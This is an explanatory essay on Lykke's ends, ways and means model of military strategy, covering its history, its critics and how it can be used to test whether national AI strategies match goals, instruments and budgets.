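# Lykke's Ends, Ways and Means Model and National AI Strategies

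## What Lykke's model says and where it came from

In the ends, ways and means model, a strategy consists of objectives (ends), courses of action for reaching them (ways) and the resources those actions use (means). Arthur F. Lykke Jr. developed the model at the US Army War College, which prepares senior officers for high command and staff posts. He taught there from 1976, first as a colonel and later as a civilian professor, and published the model for a wide military readership in May 1989. He wrote it as an equation, strategy = ends + ways + means, and drew it as a three-legged stool. Hoffman (2020) calls the formula common shorthand in American joint military education, but notes that it has recently drawn sharp criticism. The three terms are not specific to war, so an analyst can also apply them to a national AI strategy, which is a government's statement of what it wants from artificial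 intelligence and how it will pursue it.

### The three terms

Lykke began by complaining that officers used the word "strategy" loosely. Some, he wrote, thought a strategy was lines on a map, and others thought it was a laundry list of national objectives. He responded by naming the parts of a strategy as ends, ways and means.

An end, in his military version, is a specific mission or task for the armed forces. His examples are to deter aggression, protect lines of communication, defend the homeland, restore lost territory and defeat an opponent. A way is the course of action that commanders settle on after sizing up the situation. Lykke called it a "military strategic concept", and his examples include forward defence (keeping troops near the likely battlefield), a strategic reserve, a show of force, stocks of equipment placed abroad in advance, and collective security with allies. Means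 are manpower, weapons, money, logistics, conventional and nuclear forces, and whatever allies can contribute. With these substitutions the general formula becomes:

Military strategy = military objectives + military strategic concepts + military resources

The plus signs work as a checklist rather than as arithmetic, since Lykke gave no units or method of summing. "Forward defence" is only a way, and Lykke warned against calling it a strategy.

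Lykke expected some readers to object that resources support a strategy without being part of it. In reply, he cited Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who counted the size of an army as a vital part of strategy, and the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who observed that peacetime strategy is expressed largely in choices among weapons systems. Lykke also made the practical argument that planners who leave resources out may end up with a strategy their forces cannot carry out. How much this matters depends on the time horizon. A long-range strategy, which Lykke called "force developmental", normally calls for forces that do not yet exist, because part of its purpose is to decide what to build. An "operational" strategy has to use existing forces, so a shortfall may be disastrous.

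The terms are easy to confuse. H. Richard Yarger, who drew on his own notes of Lykke's lectures for a chapter in Bartholomees's *U.S. Army War College Guide to National Security Issues* (2012), gives some rules of thumb. Ends are stated with a verb (deter war, promote regional stability), while means are named without one and can usually be counted (troops, dollars, trucks, facilities). A way explains how the means will serve the end, so diplomacy is a way and diplomats are means. To tell an end from a way, one can ask "in order to do what?" If the question has a sensible answer, that answer is probably the real end. Yarger concedes that the terms are confusing partly because a way at one level of command often becomes the end for the level below.

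### The stool, and what to do when it tilts

Lykke drew a stool whose seat is military strategy and whose legs are objectives, concepts and resources. National security rests on the seat. If one leg is shorter than the others, the seat tilts and national security may slide off. Lykke called the angle of the tilt "risk", which he defined as the possibility of loss or damage, or of not achieving an objective. He thought officers had a duty to work out how large the risk is and to tell civilian leaders about it forcefully. In Yarger's version, some tilt always remains, because no state has enough resources, or a clever enough concept, to be certain of success against competitors.

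The ways can also be the leg that doesn't fit. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Kennedy administration had a clear end, removing Soviet missiles from Cuba, and ample forces. The danger lay in choosing the way, because diplomatic pressure, a blockade, air strikes and an invasion had very different chances of succeeding and of starting a wider war.

In Lykke's own worked example, the means fall short. In January 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would repel any outside attempt to gain control of the Persian Gulf region, by military force if necessary. This was a statement of policy, and planners still had to derive military ends from it. Lykke suggested two: keeping the Strait of Hormuz open, and defending the key oil fields, refineries and ports. The way might be to draw a rapid deployment force from the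 strategic reserve and send it out in a crisis. Lykke plainly doubted that the country had enough transport aircraft and ships to get such a force there.

One remedy is to add means by building the aircraft and ships, which Lykke thought could take years. Another is to change the way. The United States could station more troops in the region beforehand, so that fewer would have to travel there, and Lykke judged this the wiser course in the short term. It would create other needs, such as bases and governments willing to host them, so fixing one element can put new demands on another. A third remedy is to lower the end, for example by promising to keep the strait open and leaving local armies to defend the oil fields.

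Lykke's article mentions a case of that last remedy, though he did not try it on the Gulf. American planners had once sized their forces to fight two and a half wars at once. They cut the figure to one and a half after China and the Soviet Union fell out and it became clear that the larger force cost too much. Lykke regarded both figures as guidelines for buying forces, not strategies. Yarger adds the option of leaving the legs as they are and knowingly accepting the risk. Webb points out in *Rethinking Strategy* (2019), a master's thesis on the model's history written at the army's Command and General Staff College, that the Gulf example stops short of an actual strategy. The example shows where the difficulty lies but leaves the planner to resolve it.

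### Three tests

The stool does not show how to judge whether its legs match. The War College taught three tests for this. Yarger credits their wording to Henry Eccles, who wrote about military logistics and taught for many years at the Naval War College.

A strategy is suitable if its success would bring about the desired effect, feasible if the available means are enough to carry out the action, and acceptable if the importance of the effect justifies the cost. Yarger applies the first test to the objective, the second to the concept, and the third to resources and concept together, but each test compares parts of the strategy with one another. Suitability compares ways with ends, feasibility compares ways with means, and acceptability compares means, along with any other losses from the chosen way, with ends.

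A strategy can pass one test and fail another. A rapid deployment force might well have kept the Gulf open if it had arrived in time, so it was suitable, but it was not feasible without the transport. A permanent garrison is more feasible, but whether it is acceptable depends on whether access to oil is worth the money and the friction with host countries.

Suitability, as Yarger words it, concerns whether attaining the objective would produce the desired effect, and an objective can be attained without producing that effect. For example, American troops might hold every refinery on the coast while mines closed the strait. An end therefore needs to be checked against the interest behind it, and the three legs of the stool alone do not provide that check.

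### From a dream to doctrine

Lykke came to the War College in the summer of 1976 because the army had left him off its list of colonels selected for command and he wanted to spend his remaining years of service teaching. In the podcast interview *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part I)* (Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt, 2020), he recalled a young assignments officer telling him that the college took only "top files". A West Point classmate recommended him, and the college accepted him as a specialist on Asia and the Pacific. Within weeks his superior, Colonel Harry Ball, proposed making him director of military strategy and mentioned that the commandant wanted a book on the subject.

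Lykke spent about a year reading in the library and listening to visiting generals and admirals, who disagreed on what "strategy" meant. The navy's speakers wanted a maritime strategy, which they defined as 600 ships. A Marine general said there was also an amphibious strategy, which required ships as well. Lykke said he dreamed one night of two pictures, one of a level stool with an American eagle on top and the other of the same stool with the resources leg partly sawn off. He got up at two in the morning and sketched the dream. The legs were labeled with the college's usual terms, objectives, concepts and resources. He changed these to ends, ways and means because his father had taught him that a teacher should make things as simple as possible.

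Lykke's article instead says the three-part idea came from General Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, during a visit to the college in 1981. Webb searched the college's archives and found no visitor's file or transcript, and Lykke himself could not remember the visit. The only evidence for the dream is Lykke's own account, given some forty years later. Whichever account is right, the idea was only modestly new. David Jablonsky, whose chapter opens the same War College guide as Yarger's, calls the framework a reworking of the traditional definition of strategy as a calculated relation of ends and means. Lykke's change was to make the course of action a separate item.

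Lykke's model was slow to gain acceptance. The head of the army's Military History Institute complained to the commandant that strategy should be taught in historical sequence, but the commandant sided with Lykke. Around 1981 two army journals rejected his article. *Parameters*, the War College's quarterly, did not accept the model or regard him as an expert, though Webb's only source for this is Lykke's recollection. *Military Review*, published at the Command and General Staff College, later confirmed that it had refused the article in March 1981. According to Lykke, its editor thought strategy was an unsuitable subject for students at the college, the army's senior tactical school.

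Lykke also had an outlet in the War College's course reader on military strategy, which he edited. In the 1982 edition, his article followed four pieces by other writers, some of whom contradicted him. By 1989, those pieces were gone and his article came first.

In late 1986 an aide to Senator Sam Nunn, the incoming chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, visited Carlisle and wanted to hear only about strategy. Lykke briefed him, and on 13 January 1987 he presented the stool to the committee, after assuring the army's leadership that he would define strategy and avoid current policy. Lykke remembered the day as a success, but Webb's reading of the transcript is that the witnesses from the other war colleges each disputed parts of the model, and that neither they nor the senators adopted its terms. The appearance still gave Lykke standing as an expert. In May 1989 *Military Review*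 published the article it had once refused, under the title "Defining Military Strategy", and its cover showed the model drawn as a Greek temple.

Webb concludes that the army adopted the model because of Lykke's position, his control of the reader and the circumstances of the 1980s, rather than because the model was sound. The army was then preparing for a large conventional war with fairly clear military objectives. Webb has good evidence for how the model came to be adopted, but weaker evidence that merit played no part, since Jablonsky reports that students responded overwhelmingly favourably to the framework. Jablonsky attributes this partly to their training on fixed formats for orders and estimates. That training may be a reason to distrust their enthusiasm, but their response does show that they found the model usable.

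The terms passed from the classroom into doctrine, the official guidance on how American forces plan and fight. The army's 2010 manual on operations, the 2017 edition of the joint planning manual and a 2018 note on strategy, all quoted by Webb, use the three terms without citing Lykke. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's planning manual, *JP 5-0*, still uses the terms, defining joint planning as working out how (the ways) to use military capabilities (the means) to achieve objectives (the ends) "within an acceptable level of risk". The Joint Chiefs' online course on the manual uses almost the same words.

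The model's place in strategy itself is less settled. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Note 1-18* (2018) emphasizes the relationship of ends, ways and means. A second note on strategy followed twenty months later. Mezzell and Hutto (2021), in *JDN 2-19*, compared the two and warned that the newer note risks giving up the integration of means and ends to "organizational impulse". Such notes circulate ideas before they become doctrine, so the change is a sign of drift rather than formal abandonment. The stool was still in daily use at the War College in 2020, when students were giving their instructors lopsided miniature stools as presents. Lykke said he had never meant the model as "the be-all and end-all" when asked about his critics in Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt's *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part 2)* (2020).

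### From military strategy to national strategy

Lykke distinguished military strategy from national strategy, also called grand strategy, which uses a country's political, economic and psychological powers together with its armed forces to secure national objectives. Military strategy is one part of national strategy. He told the senators he believed the formula would work for any kind of strategy, including political and economic strategy. But his stool and his examples were all military, and as Webb notes, he never showed how the formula would work for the other kinds.

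Yarger credits Lykke's colleague Jablonsky with raising the model to the political level. By 2001, when Cerami and Holcomb's *U.S. Army War College Guide to Strategy* appeared, the college had put balancing ends, ways and means at the core of its approach to national security strategy as well as military strategy. Yarger says that doing this properly requires all three to belong to the same level. A national end needs national resources and national ways, which draw on diplomacy, economic power, information and armed force. Military doctrine offers little help with national strategy, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Note 2-19* (2019) does not cover it.

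The condition matters because a way at one level of strategy can be an end at the level below. A government may build a larger army as a way of defending the country. For the general in charge of recruitment, the larger army is the end, and advertising and enlistment bonuses are among the ways. Someone who compares the end from one level with the means from another may see a gap between them that doesn't exist, or miss a real one. A national AI strategy spans several levels, from the aims of a head of government down to the budget of a single research agency.

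## Why strategists dispute the formula

Critics' main complaints about Lykke's model are that its arithmetic is wrong, that it encourages planners to start from the resources they have, that it leaves out the opponent, and that it treats ends as fixed while leaving ways vague. Lykke heard early versions of several of these complaints in January 1987 from the three witnesses who testified beside him in the Senate.

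### The arithmetic

Suppose a staff takes the plus signs literally and scores each part of a strategy from 0 to 10. With these invented scores, an attractive strategy with no resources at all beats a modest one that has some of everything:

| | Ends | Ways | Means | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfunded strategy | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest strategy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 64 |

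Adding the scores ranks the unfunded strategy first, although nobody could carry it out. Ranking by the lowest score or by the product reverses the order. Webb makes the general point that a strategy without an end, a way or any means is useless, whereas a sum still has a value when one term is missing.

Changing the rule for combining scores does not fully fix the formula. Suppose one strategy scores 9, 9 and 3, while the modest one scores 4 on all three. The first ranks lower by lowest score (3 against 4) but much higher by product (243 against 64). Choosing a rule therefore requires deciding how far a good objective and a clever concept can make up for limited resources, which Lykke's equation does not specify.

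It is also unclear what a score for an end would measure. If it measures ambition, a more ambitious aim always raises the total, yet in Lykke's Persian Gulf example one of the remedies was to lower the aim. If it measures how well chosen the aim is, the score already depends on the ways and means, because choosing an aim well partly means choosing one the country can reach. Webb, drawing on a 2018 critique by Richard Berkebile, calls this problem multicollinearity, the statistical term for explanatory factors that move together, which prevents an analyst from telling how much each contributes to the result.

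Webb also points out that the sum and the stool are two different models, and that Lykke never explained the difference. Lengthening any one leg raises the sum, but it may tilt the stool. A stool with three legs of length 1 is as level as one with three legs of length 8, so the parts of a strategy can fit one another and still fail to achieve the objective.

Defenders reply that Lykke never meant anyone to treat the formula as arithmetic. Elkus (2014), a critic of the framework, grants in *Beyond Strategy as a Means to an End* that Lykke offered the three terms as questions for students to ask, not as variables, but he thinks American military culture was likely to turn them into a formula anyway. M. L. Cavanaugh, an army strategist, gave an example in a 2017 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He had shown a draft strategy to a senior officer, who was disappointed and wanted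 a clearer "ends, ways, means analysis".

The War College has since moved away from the equation. Jacqueline Whitt, who taught strategy there and later interviewed Lykke, wrote in August 2017 in War Room, the college's online journal, that the college no longer assigned his article and now defined strategy as an "alignment" of ends, ways and means, informed by risk. Milevski (2019), in *Western strategy's two logics*, complains that the college did not explain how aligning differs from balancing. Reading the terms as questions avoids the invented scores, but ends, ways and means can still be in balance when all three are inadequate.

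### Planning from what is available

In 1987 Gregory Foster of the National Defense University warned the senators that the traditional view of strategy could drag their debates into "programmatic detail". Jeffrey Meiser, a political scientist who had taught at the same university, developed that worry into the best-known attack on the model in *Ends+Ways+Means=(Bad) Strategy*, which *Parameters* published in the winter of 2016–17. He acknowledged that the formula had once helped planners avoid aims beyond their resources, but argued that it had since become a "crutch" with the effect of "neutering the ways". In his view, planners look at the tools they have and ask whether there are enough of them, without having to explain why using them would bring about the result.

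Budgeting can make this worse. Modern War Institute's *Beyond Ends Ways and Means* observes that a government needs enough diplomats, but that what they do matters more than their number. Careful attention to ways could in theory correct an overemphasis on numbers, but the essay argues that in practice officials encounter the model through a budget process, which deals in quantities.

Meiser's example was the 2009 review of American policy in Afghanistan. That December President Barack Obama ordered 30,000 more troops there, hoping to stabilize the country and prepare a gradual exit. Warden (2013), in *Was Obama’s 2009 Afghanistan Surge Based on Sound Strategy?*, credits Obama with weighing several options but questions the logic of the plan he chose. The additional troops were only the means. To explain how they would stabilize the country, a planner would have to argue, for instance, that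 the troops could make contested districts safe, that people in safer districts would accept the government in Kabul, and that Afghan forces could hold the ground after the Americans left. If one of those assumptions proved wrong, the plan would fail even if the army delivered every soldier on time.

Meiser proposes instead to define strategy as a theory of success, an explanation of why the chosen actions should cause the desired result. Barry Posen had earlier described grand strategy as a state's theory of how to "cause" security for itself, and Eliot Cohen had called strategy a theory of victory. Meiser and Nath argue in *The Strategy Delusion* that there is no strategy without a theory of success. Meiser also wants strategists to look for ways to create advantage, develop new sources of power and exploit an opponent's weaknesses, instead of treating their resources as given.

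The article started a dispute, and in spring 2017 *Parameters* printed an exchange between Meiser and four respondents: Gregory Miller, Chris Rogers, Francis Park and William Owen. Webb lists the exchange among the writings that question the framework. In *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, Meiser (2024) recalled that former colleagues had likened his article to *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a manual that includes instructions for making explosives.

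Whitt replies that the rival definitions contain the same three parts. In Posen's phrase, security is the end and how to produce it is the way, and no state could work out the way without considering its means. This reply is fair as far as vocabulary goes, but Meiser's complaint is about what planners write under "ways". They can name a course of action there and satisfy the formula without giving any reason to expect the action to work.

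By 2024 Meiser had heard that "theory of success" was itself becoming a buzzword, and he offered a method in its place. The strategist begins with a theory of the challenge, a diagram with arrows running from root causes through more immediate causes to the problem and then to its harmful effects. Meiser likes diagrams because a writer can easily hint at a cause in words without committing to one. In the theory of success, the strategist then explains where on the diagram to intervene and why that should help. The Marshall Plan, for example, targeted hunger and poverty as root causes of communism's appeal in Western Europe. Root causes offer the most leverage but are hard to change, and Meiser cites the attempt to remake Iraq as a warning. Acting on the problem itself has more predictable results but is less likely to bring further benefits.

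The last part is a theory of failure, which changes the meaning of risk. Lykke attributed risk to a mismatch among ends, ways and means, but Meiser thinks it nearly always comes from misjudging what an action will cause. His example is the American withdrawal from Afghanistan under President Joe Biden. As Meiser reconstructs it, the administration assumed that a fast withdrawal would keep American casualties low without immediately destabilizing the country. A theory of failure would have included the possibility that Afghan forces would rapidly collapse. Officials could then have considered a slower withdrawal, more support for those forces or an even faster evacuation.

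Examples are limited support for a claim as strong as "nearly always", and Meiser concedes that resources sometimes run short. He also starts from challenges because he finds that goals stated apart from real problems tend to be vague. But a situation is a problem only for someone who wants something else, so the strategist still needs ends to say which effects are harmful.

### The missing opponent

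Colonel Dennis Drew of the Air University, the air force's centre for officer education, told the senators in 1987 that Lykke had left out the nature of the conflict, which affects ends, ways and means alike. Fighting revolutionaries requires coordinating political and military action "right down to the battlefield itself", and may require specially trained troops and modified equipment. Planners for nuclear war have hardly any experience to reason from. In Webb's summary, Drew also thought the model neglected the enemy, especially one waging total war against a United States waging a limited one. Such an enemy may accept losses that Washington would not.

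Milevski grounds this objection in theory by separating two logics in strategy: the instrumental logic of using means for a purpose, and the adversarial logic of contending with someone who is trying to stop you. Clausewitz's definition of war, an act of violence to impose our will on the enemy, contains both. Lykke's formula contains only the instrumental logic. It includes risk but does not tie it to anything an adversary does. Milevski argues that a strategist who follows the formula may choose plausible means with no idea whether they will work against resistance.

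In Lykke's Gulf example, a planner could compare the troops with the transport aircraft, find enough of both, and never ask what the Soviet Union would do once the first troops landed.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, does put the opponent at the centre. Milevski does not think game theory can replace Lykke's model, because it covers only decisions, not how well people carry them out. Folding in poker takes no skill beyond the decision itself, but an army can make the right decision and carry it out badly.

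Elkus points out that a strategist can balance ends, ways and means terribly and still win because the opponent has balanced them worse. A well-balanced strategy can presumably also lose to a better one. The balance of one side's strategy is therefore a poor guide to who will win unless one also examines the rival's.

Whitt agrees that a strategy that ignores the adversary is deficient, but says nothing in the model stops anyone from considering one. She suggests stretching the metaphor, for instance by asking what happens to the stool on a muddy field instead of a concrete floor. Milevski thinks much of the criticism applies more to careless users than to the model, since Lykke assumed his readers already knew a good deal about war. That defence works for those readers, but people use a short checklist to avoid forgetting important things, and leaving out the opponent is a serious omission.

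### Fixed ends and vague ways

Lykke's method starts from a clear objective. Robert Wood of the Naval War College told the senators that policy rarely supplies one, because it mixes interests, values, assumptions and principles. He wanted strategists to prepare a range of options for changing situations. According to Webb, the other three witnesses all believed objectives would change during a war, so policymakers could not realistically settle them in advance.

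Webb thinks this problem seemed less important in the 1980s than it does today. In 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced six conditions for sending American forces into combat. They required clear objectives and overwhelming force, so in Lykke's terms the army would be assured of its ends and means before the fighting began. Webb observes that in later interventions, from Somalia to Iraq, the American military struggled to turn battlefield successes into lasting strategic success.

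Cavanaugh goes further and says that ends "don't really end". His example is that American troops are still in Germany and Japan, though the Allies won the Second World War. The example doesn't fully support his claim, because defeating Germany and Japan was a definite end, which the Allies achieved before they took on new ones.

A better version of the argument sorts problems by how well anyone understands them. Elkus, following Christopher Paparone, notes that planners can calculate the most efficient way to move forces over a distance. When allies disagree about what the problem is, negotiation matters more than calculation. When causes are too entangled to trace, strategists should keep rethinking the problem and accept a "good enough" result instead of a final end state. Milevski cautions that strategy is fundamentally about consequences, so giving up on ends altogether would mean giving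 up on strategy. Strategists can meet the objection by treating an end as provisional and saying what would make them revise it.

The problem with ways is more basic. Webb shows that Lykke described them as courses of action, methods of applying force and "military strategic concepts", without saying how these differ. A course of action responds to a particular situation, whereas a concept such as forward defence is a general approach that a planner could take from a manual. Lykke said that planners may combine several concepts, but not how to combine them or how to tell whether one suits the case. Webb also sees a danger of circularity, because the way a planner picks may turn out to be the whole strategy. Lykke warned against confusing ways with strategy but gave no test for telling them apart.

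Milevski adds that the formula lets a planner fill in the "ways" with either a detailed account of how the forces will fight or a label such as "Shock and Awe". Experts may know what tactics the label stands for, but other readers may not. This is the model's most damaging gap, since ways were what Lykke added. It also helps to explain Meiser's complaint, because means come with numbers, and a staff with only a slogan for its ways will naturally spend its time on the means.

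### A feasibility check or a starting point

Cavanaugh would keep the model only for checking whether the means are enough for the task. If getting a tank to Timbuktu takes five hundred gallons of fuel, a planner can check whether there is enough. For strategy itself, he prefers a theory of how and why to succeed against a competitor. As evidence against the model, he also notes that since the army adopted it, the United States has fought an inconclusive Gulf War, withdrawn from Somalia and become stuck in Iraq and Afghanistan.

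Cavanaugh concedes that correlation is not causation. Webb is less cautious and says the model "contributed significantly" to thirty years of poor strategy. Whitt points to other possible causes, including domestic politics, the cultures of the armed services, relations between civilian and military leaders, and the difficulty of the work. Whitt's argument is stronger because neither Cavanaugh nor Webb compares strategies made with the model to strategies made without it. Results are also an unreliable measure of a strategy's quality, given Elkus's point about incompetent rivals.

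The two sides agree more about what the model is good for than their tone suggests. Whitt says that without the three terms people mistake means for ends, or list what they want and what they have and call that a strategy. She finds this fault in recent American national security strategies, which contain many wishes but little about how the instruments of power would fulfil them. Meiser criticizes the same series of documents for goals that have little to do with the actual strategy. Whitt would have planners use the model alongside other metaphors, while Cavanaugh would limit it to planning.

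Whether that counts as a demotion depends on where planning stops and strategy begins, which is still disputed. Small Wars Journal (2025) objects to civilians treating the two words as synonyms, but acknowledges that strategic studies has no universally accepted definition of strategy. Military Strategy Magazine (2025), which Owen edits, admits that until recently 75 per cent of submissions went unpublished, mostly because they did not fit even a loose definition. It now takes military strategy to cover discussions "below policy and above battle".

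Cavanaugh's proposal would also discard something useful, because a feasibility check alone leaves out the War College's other two tests, suitability and acceptability. Meiser's question about cause and effect fits naturally under suitability. But a planner can pass that test by just answering "yes", whereas a theory of success requires the planner to write down the reason.

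## How to test whether a national AI strategy's goals, methods and resources match

An analyst can use Lykke's terms to test a national AI strategy by building a table. The first column lists the government's stated ends. Governments often list a way, such as opening a research centre, among their goals, and asking Yarger's question, "in order to do what?", helps to identify the end it serves. The second column lists the policy instruments meant to serve each end, such as grants, laws or tax breaks, with a sentence on why each should work, which is a short theory of success. The third column lists each instrument's budget, its staff, the compute it needs and the body responsible for it.

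The analyst then marks the gaps. An end may have no instrument, an instrument may have no money or nobody in charge, and money may serve no stated end. Governments often put the money in an annual budget or another ministry's plan, so the analyst should mark an empty cell "not stated" rather than a gap until someone has checked those documents.

### One goal, with figures

Suppose a government announces that 200 public hospitals will use AI to help read X-rays by 2030. When asked why, the health minister says that patients should get their results in five days instead of ten. The shorter wait is the end, and using AI in hospitals is a way to achieve it.

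In this invented case, each hospital needs $600,000 for software and installation, $10,000 to train each of five radiologists, and $50,000 for each of two processors in a shared computing centre. The law forbids hospitals to use the software until a public body has tested it, and the testing costs $8 million however many hospitals take part.

| Instrument | Needed for 200 hospitals | Provided | Responsible body | Hospitals covered |
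|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation grants | $120 million | $90 million | Health ministry | 150 |
| Training for 1,000 radiologists | $10 million | $10 million | Medical schools | 200 |
| Computing centre with 400 processors | $20 million | $12 million | Not stated | 120 |
| Safety testing | $8 million | None | Not stated | 0 |

The government has provided $112 million of the $158 million it needs, or 71 per cent, yet no hospital can legally switch the software on. Another $8 million for testing would let 120 hospitals start, and $3 million more for processors would raise that to 150. Alternatively, the government could pay for the testing and equip 138 hospitals by dividing the existing $112 million differently. Checking only the total would reveal the shortage of money but not the poor allocation.

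These results depend on the unit costs, which an analyst will often have to estimate. If installation costs $900,000 per hospital, the grants cover only 100 hospitals, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. The table also can't show whether the way suits the end. If patients wait mainly because hospitals have too few X-ray machines, software in all 200 hospitals will barely shorten the wait.

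### Goals without instruments

No published study appears to use Lykke's terms "ends, ways and means" to assess a national AI strategy. Military writers have used them to discuss how AI affects strategy, but not to test whether a government's AI plan is coherent. The evidence comes from policy researchers who examine parts of the relationship between goals, methods and resources in other terms.

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) is the closest match. It codes national strategies for twelve objectives, ten instruments and eight foresight methods, such as expert panels and scenarios. It gives the sample as "15-20" strategies and lists twenty countries. The objectives correspond to Lykke's ends. The instruments are mostly ways, though research funding is closer to means. Foresight has no counterpart in Lykke's formula.

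Two people independently scored each document, rating every pairing of an objective with an instrument from 0 to 3. A pair scored 0 if either item was absent, 1 if both appeared without a connection, 2 if the text implied a connection, and 3 if it stated the connection and explained how it worked. The two coders' agreement was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

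Economic goals were the best matched, with about 85 per cent of the strategies explicitly connecting competitiveness with research funding. Ethical goals were nearly as common, but governments often gave them no instrument or described it in little detail. Thirty per cent of the strategies included both a workforce goal and a skills programme but did not connect them. A checklist that only recorded whether each was present would miss this gap, even if the goal was to retrain factory workers and the programme paid for doctorates.

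Azin and Zandhessami's study is decent evidence that these gaps exist but weak evidence of how common they are. They report that 72 per cent of strategies strongly connected public-sector reform with the creation of new institutions, but also that only 70 per cent contained either item. They may have used different denominators, though they don't give any. They call ethics the most prevalent mismatch, yet 85 per cent of strategies had ethical goals and 68 per cent connected them strongly with regulation. If those figures share a base, the mismatch affects 17 per cent of strategies, fewer than the 30 per cent with the skills gap. The newest strategy they list dates from September 2021, so their account of trends up to 2025 seems to rest on three countries.

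It also tests a strategy's wording rather than whether its resources are sufficient. The researchers collected budget documents, but a pair could still get the top score without enough funding. In the hospital example, a well-written paragraph on safety testing would score 3 even if the testing had no budget.

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) looked for national AI strategies in 205 countries and found that 95 had published one. They coded 74 national documents and three regional ones, leaving out those that were not in English or not publicly accessible. They sorted the contents into goals, approaches and principles, which correspond roughly to ends, ways and limits on acceptable ways. They coded each item only as present or absent, so their data do not include amounts of money or links between particular goals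 and approaches.

Of the 74 national strategies, 71 included support for research and 68 included ethical use of AI. Building capacity appeared as a goal in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59, compared with 23 for human rights and 15 for national security. Fewer than 30 listed legislative and regulatory efforts among their approaches, so at least 39 endorsed ethical AI without listing that approach. Those endorsements aren't necessarily empty, because some of the governments may rely on voluntary codes, technical standards or existing laws, but an analyst can use the gap to decide which row of the table to check.

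The two studies disagree about how common regulation is. Azin and Zandhessami found regulatory frameworks in 75 per cent of their strategies, while Faveri and Bhasin's figure is below 41 per cent. The samples differ, and "regulatory framework" is probably a looser category than a focus on legislation. Anyone who quotes such a percentage should say what the coders counted.

The most popular goals are also hard to test. Capacity is usually a means to something else, so Yarger's question applies to it. Leadership depends on what other countries do, and if it means ranking near the top worldwide, most of the governments behind those 59 documents cannot achieve it. Kenya's 2025 strategy sets a narrower goal, becoming Africa's leading AI hub, which at least makes clear that its competitors are other African countries.

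### When regional and national goals differ

A national strategy may also borrow its ends from a regional body, which raises Yarger's problem of levels again. Faveri and Bhasin compared national documents with the strategies of the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. African governments followed their regional strategy most closely, and only two of their national goals were missing from it. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little capacity may have used the regional strategy as a template. If so, close agreement on ends is a reason to look harder at the means, since copying a goal costs a government much less than funding it.

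EU member states largely shared the European Commission's goals of AI leadership and greater capacity, and its emphasis on regulation. They gave less attention than the Commission to diversity and inclusion, and more to human rights and national security. The EU plan in the study dates from 2025, later than nearly all the national strategies, so the agreement doesn't show that member states followed it. The Nordic-Baltic document shared only five goals with the national strategies and was closer to a declaration of values than a plan for action.

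Each row of the test should record who set the goal and who funds it. A member state may look short of funds for a goal that the EU budget pays for, or it may have adopted a European goal that neither its own budget nor the EU's covers.

### Measuring progress

The table describes a plan at publication. To know whether the plan is working, officials also need indicators and someone to collect the data. Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) had contributed to the revision of Brazil's 2021 strategy, and in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* they worked out what monitoring the strategy would require.

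The researchers started with 56 candidate indicators from a research organisation affiliated with Brazil's science ministry. Thirty of these concerned the production of knowledge, such as patents and papers, and none concerned investment, which belongs to the "means" in Lykke's model. After comparing the list with the strategies of twelve other countries, they chose 30 indicators, only nine of them from the original list. The additions included public and private investment in AI research and the number of large computing centres for AI.

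The researchers then matched the 30 indicators with the nine themes of the Brazilian strategy. The three indicators for revenue from AI products, young research groups and large computing centres did not fit any theme, which Pelissari and colleagues call a blind spot. Public security had a single indicator, "ethical pillars in AI", which would not measure how well police were using the technology. The government also did not initially assign the strategy's roughly 50 actions to particular bodies, so no body would have been clearly responsible for a missed target.

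A good fit between indicators and themes is only limited evidence that a strategy's actions are being measured. Pelissari and colleagues acknowledge that the themes were broad enough to fit other sets of indicators too. They matched indicators with whole themes because checking every action by hand was impractical, so a theme can look covered even if nobody measures most of its actions. Brazil's government has since turned to two of the weak spots. In a 2024 announcement that the researchers cite, it promised a supercomputer and 23 billion reais of investment over four years.

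Among the other twelve countries, they found that Argentina, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Korea used indicators systematically. France, India and the United Kingdom planned to do so, while Australia, Chile, China and the United States did neither. Indicators alone are not enough. Argentina's government defined more than 70 without saying where the data would come from. Australia's government had budgets and schedules for its short-term measures but no clear indicators.

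Findings on which EU members set performance indicators for their AI strategies are inconsistent. Drawing on earlier work, Pelissari and colleagues write that only Finland, France and Hungary had done so, but their own review found no indicators in the French strategy and many in the German one. Germany published some of its material in an update and on separate websites, so the findings may depend on which documents a researcher reads.

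### What auditors can add

Auditors can ask officials for records that never appear in a published strategy. In the United States, this is the job of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared the Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy and its associated plans with the characteristics of a comprehensive strategy. The nine documents did not fully describe resources and investments, or the risks of adopting AI. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that milestones and performance measures were also incomplete, but that the department had done better on goals and ethical values. The documents therefore stated the department's ends but left out much of the information needed to judge whether those ends were feasible.

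In November 2023, after that audit, the department issued a new strategy for data, analytics and AI, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. The new strategy included the four principles of GAO's accountability framework: data, governance, performance and monitoring. These overlap with the characteristics the auditors had looked for, but none is a budget, so the closure does not prove that the department had matched its goals with money. Another defence AI strategy followed on 9 January 2026. GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026) describes its efforts as near-term and measurable.

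GAO recommended that the department set out the staffing actions that would support its strategic goals and use consistent terms for AI work. The department said in August 2024 that it had completed a staffing plan and aligned it better with its AI strategy, but GAO lists the recommendation as only partially addressed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate June 2023 report with the same main title, found that the department had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI. Without an agreed way of buying AI, a department could fail the feasibility test even if it had enough money.

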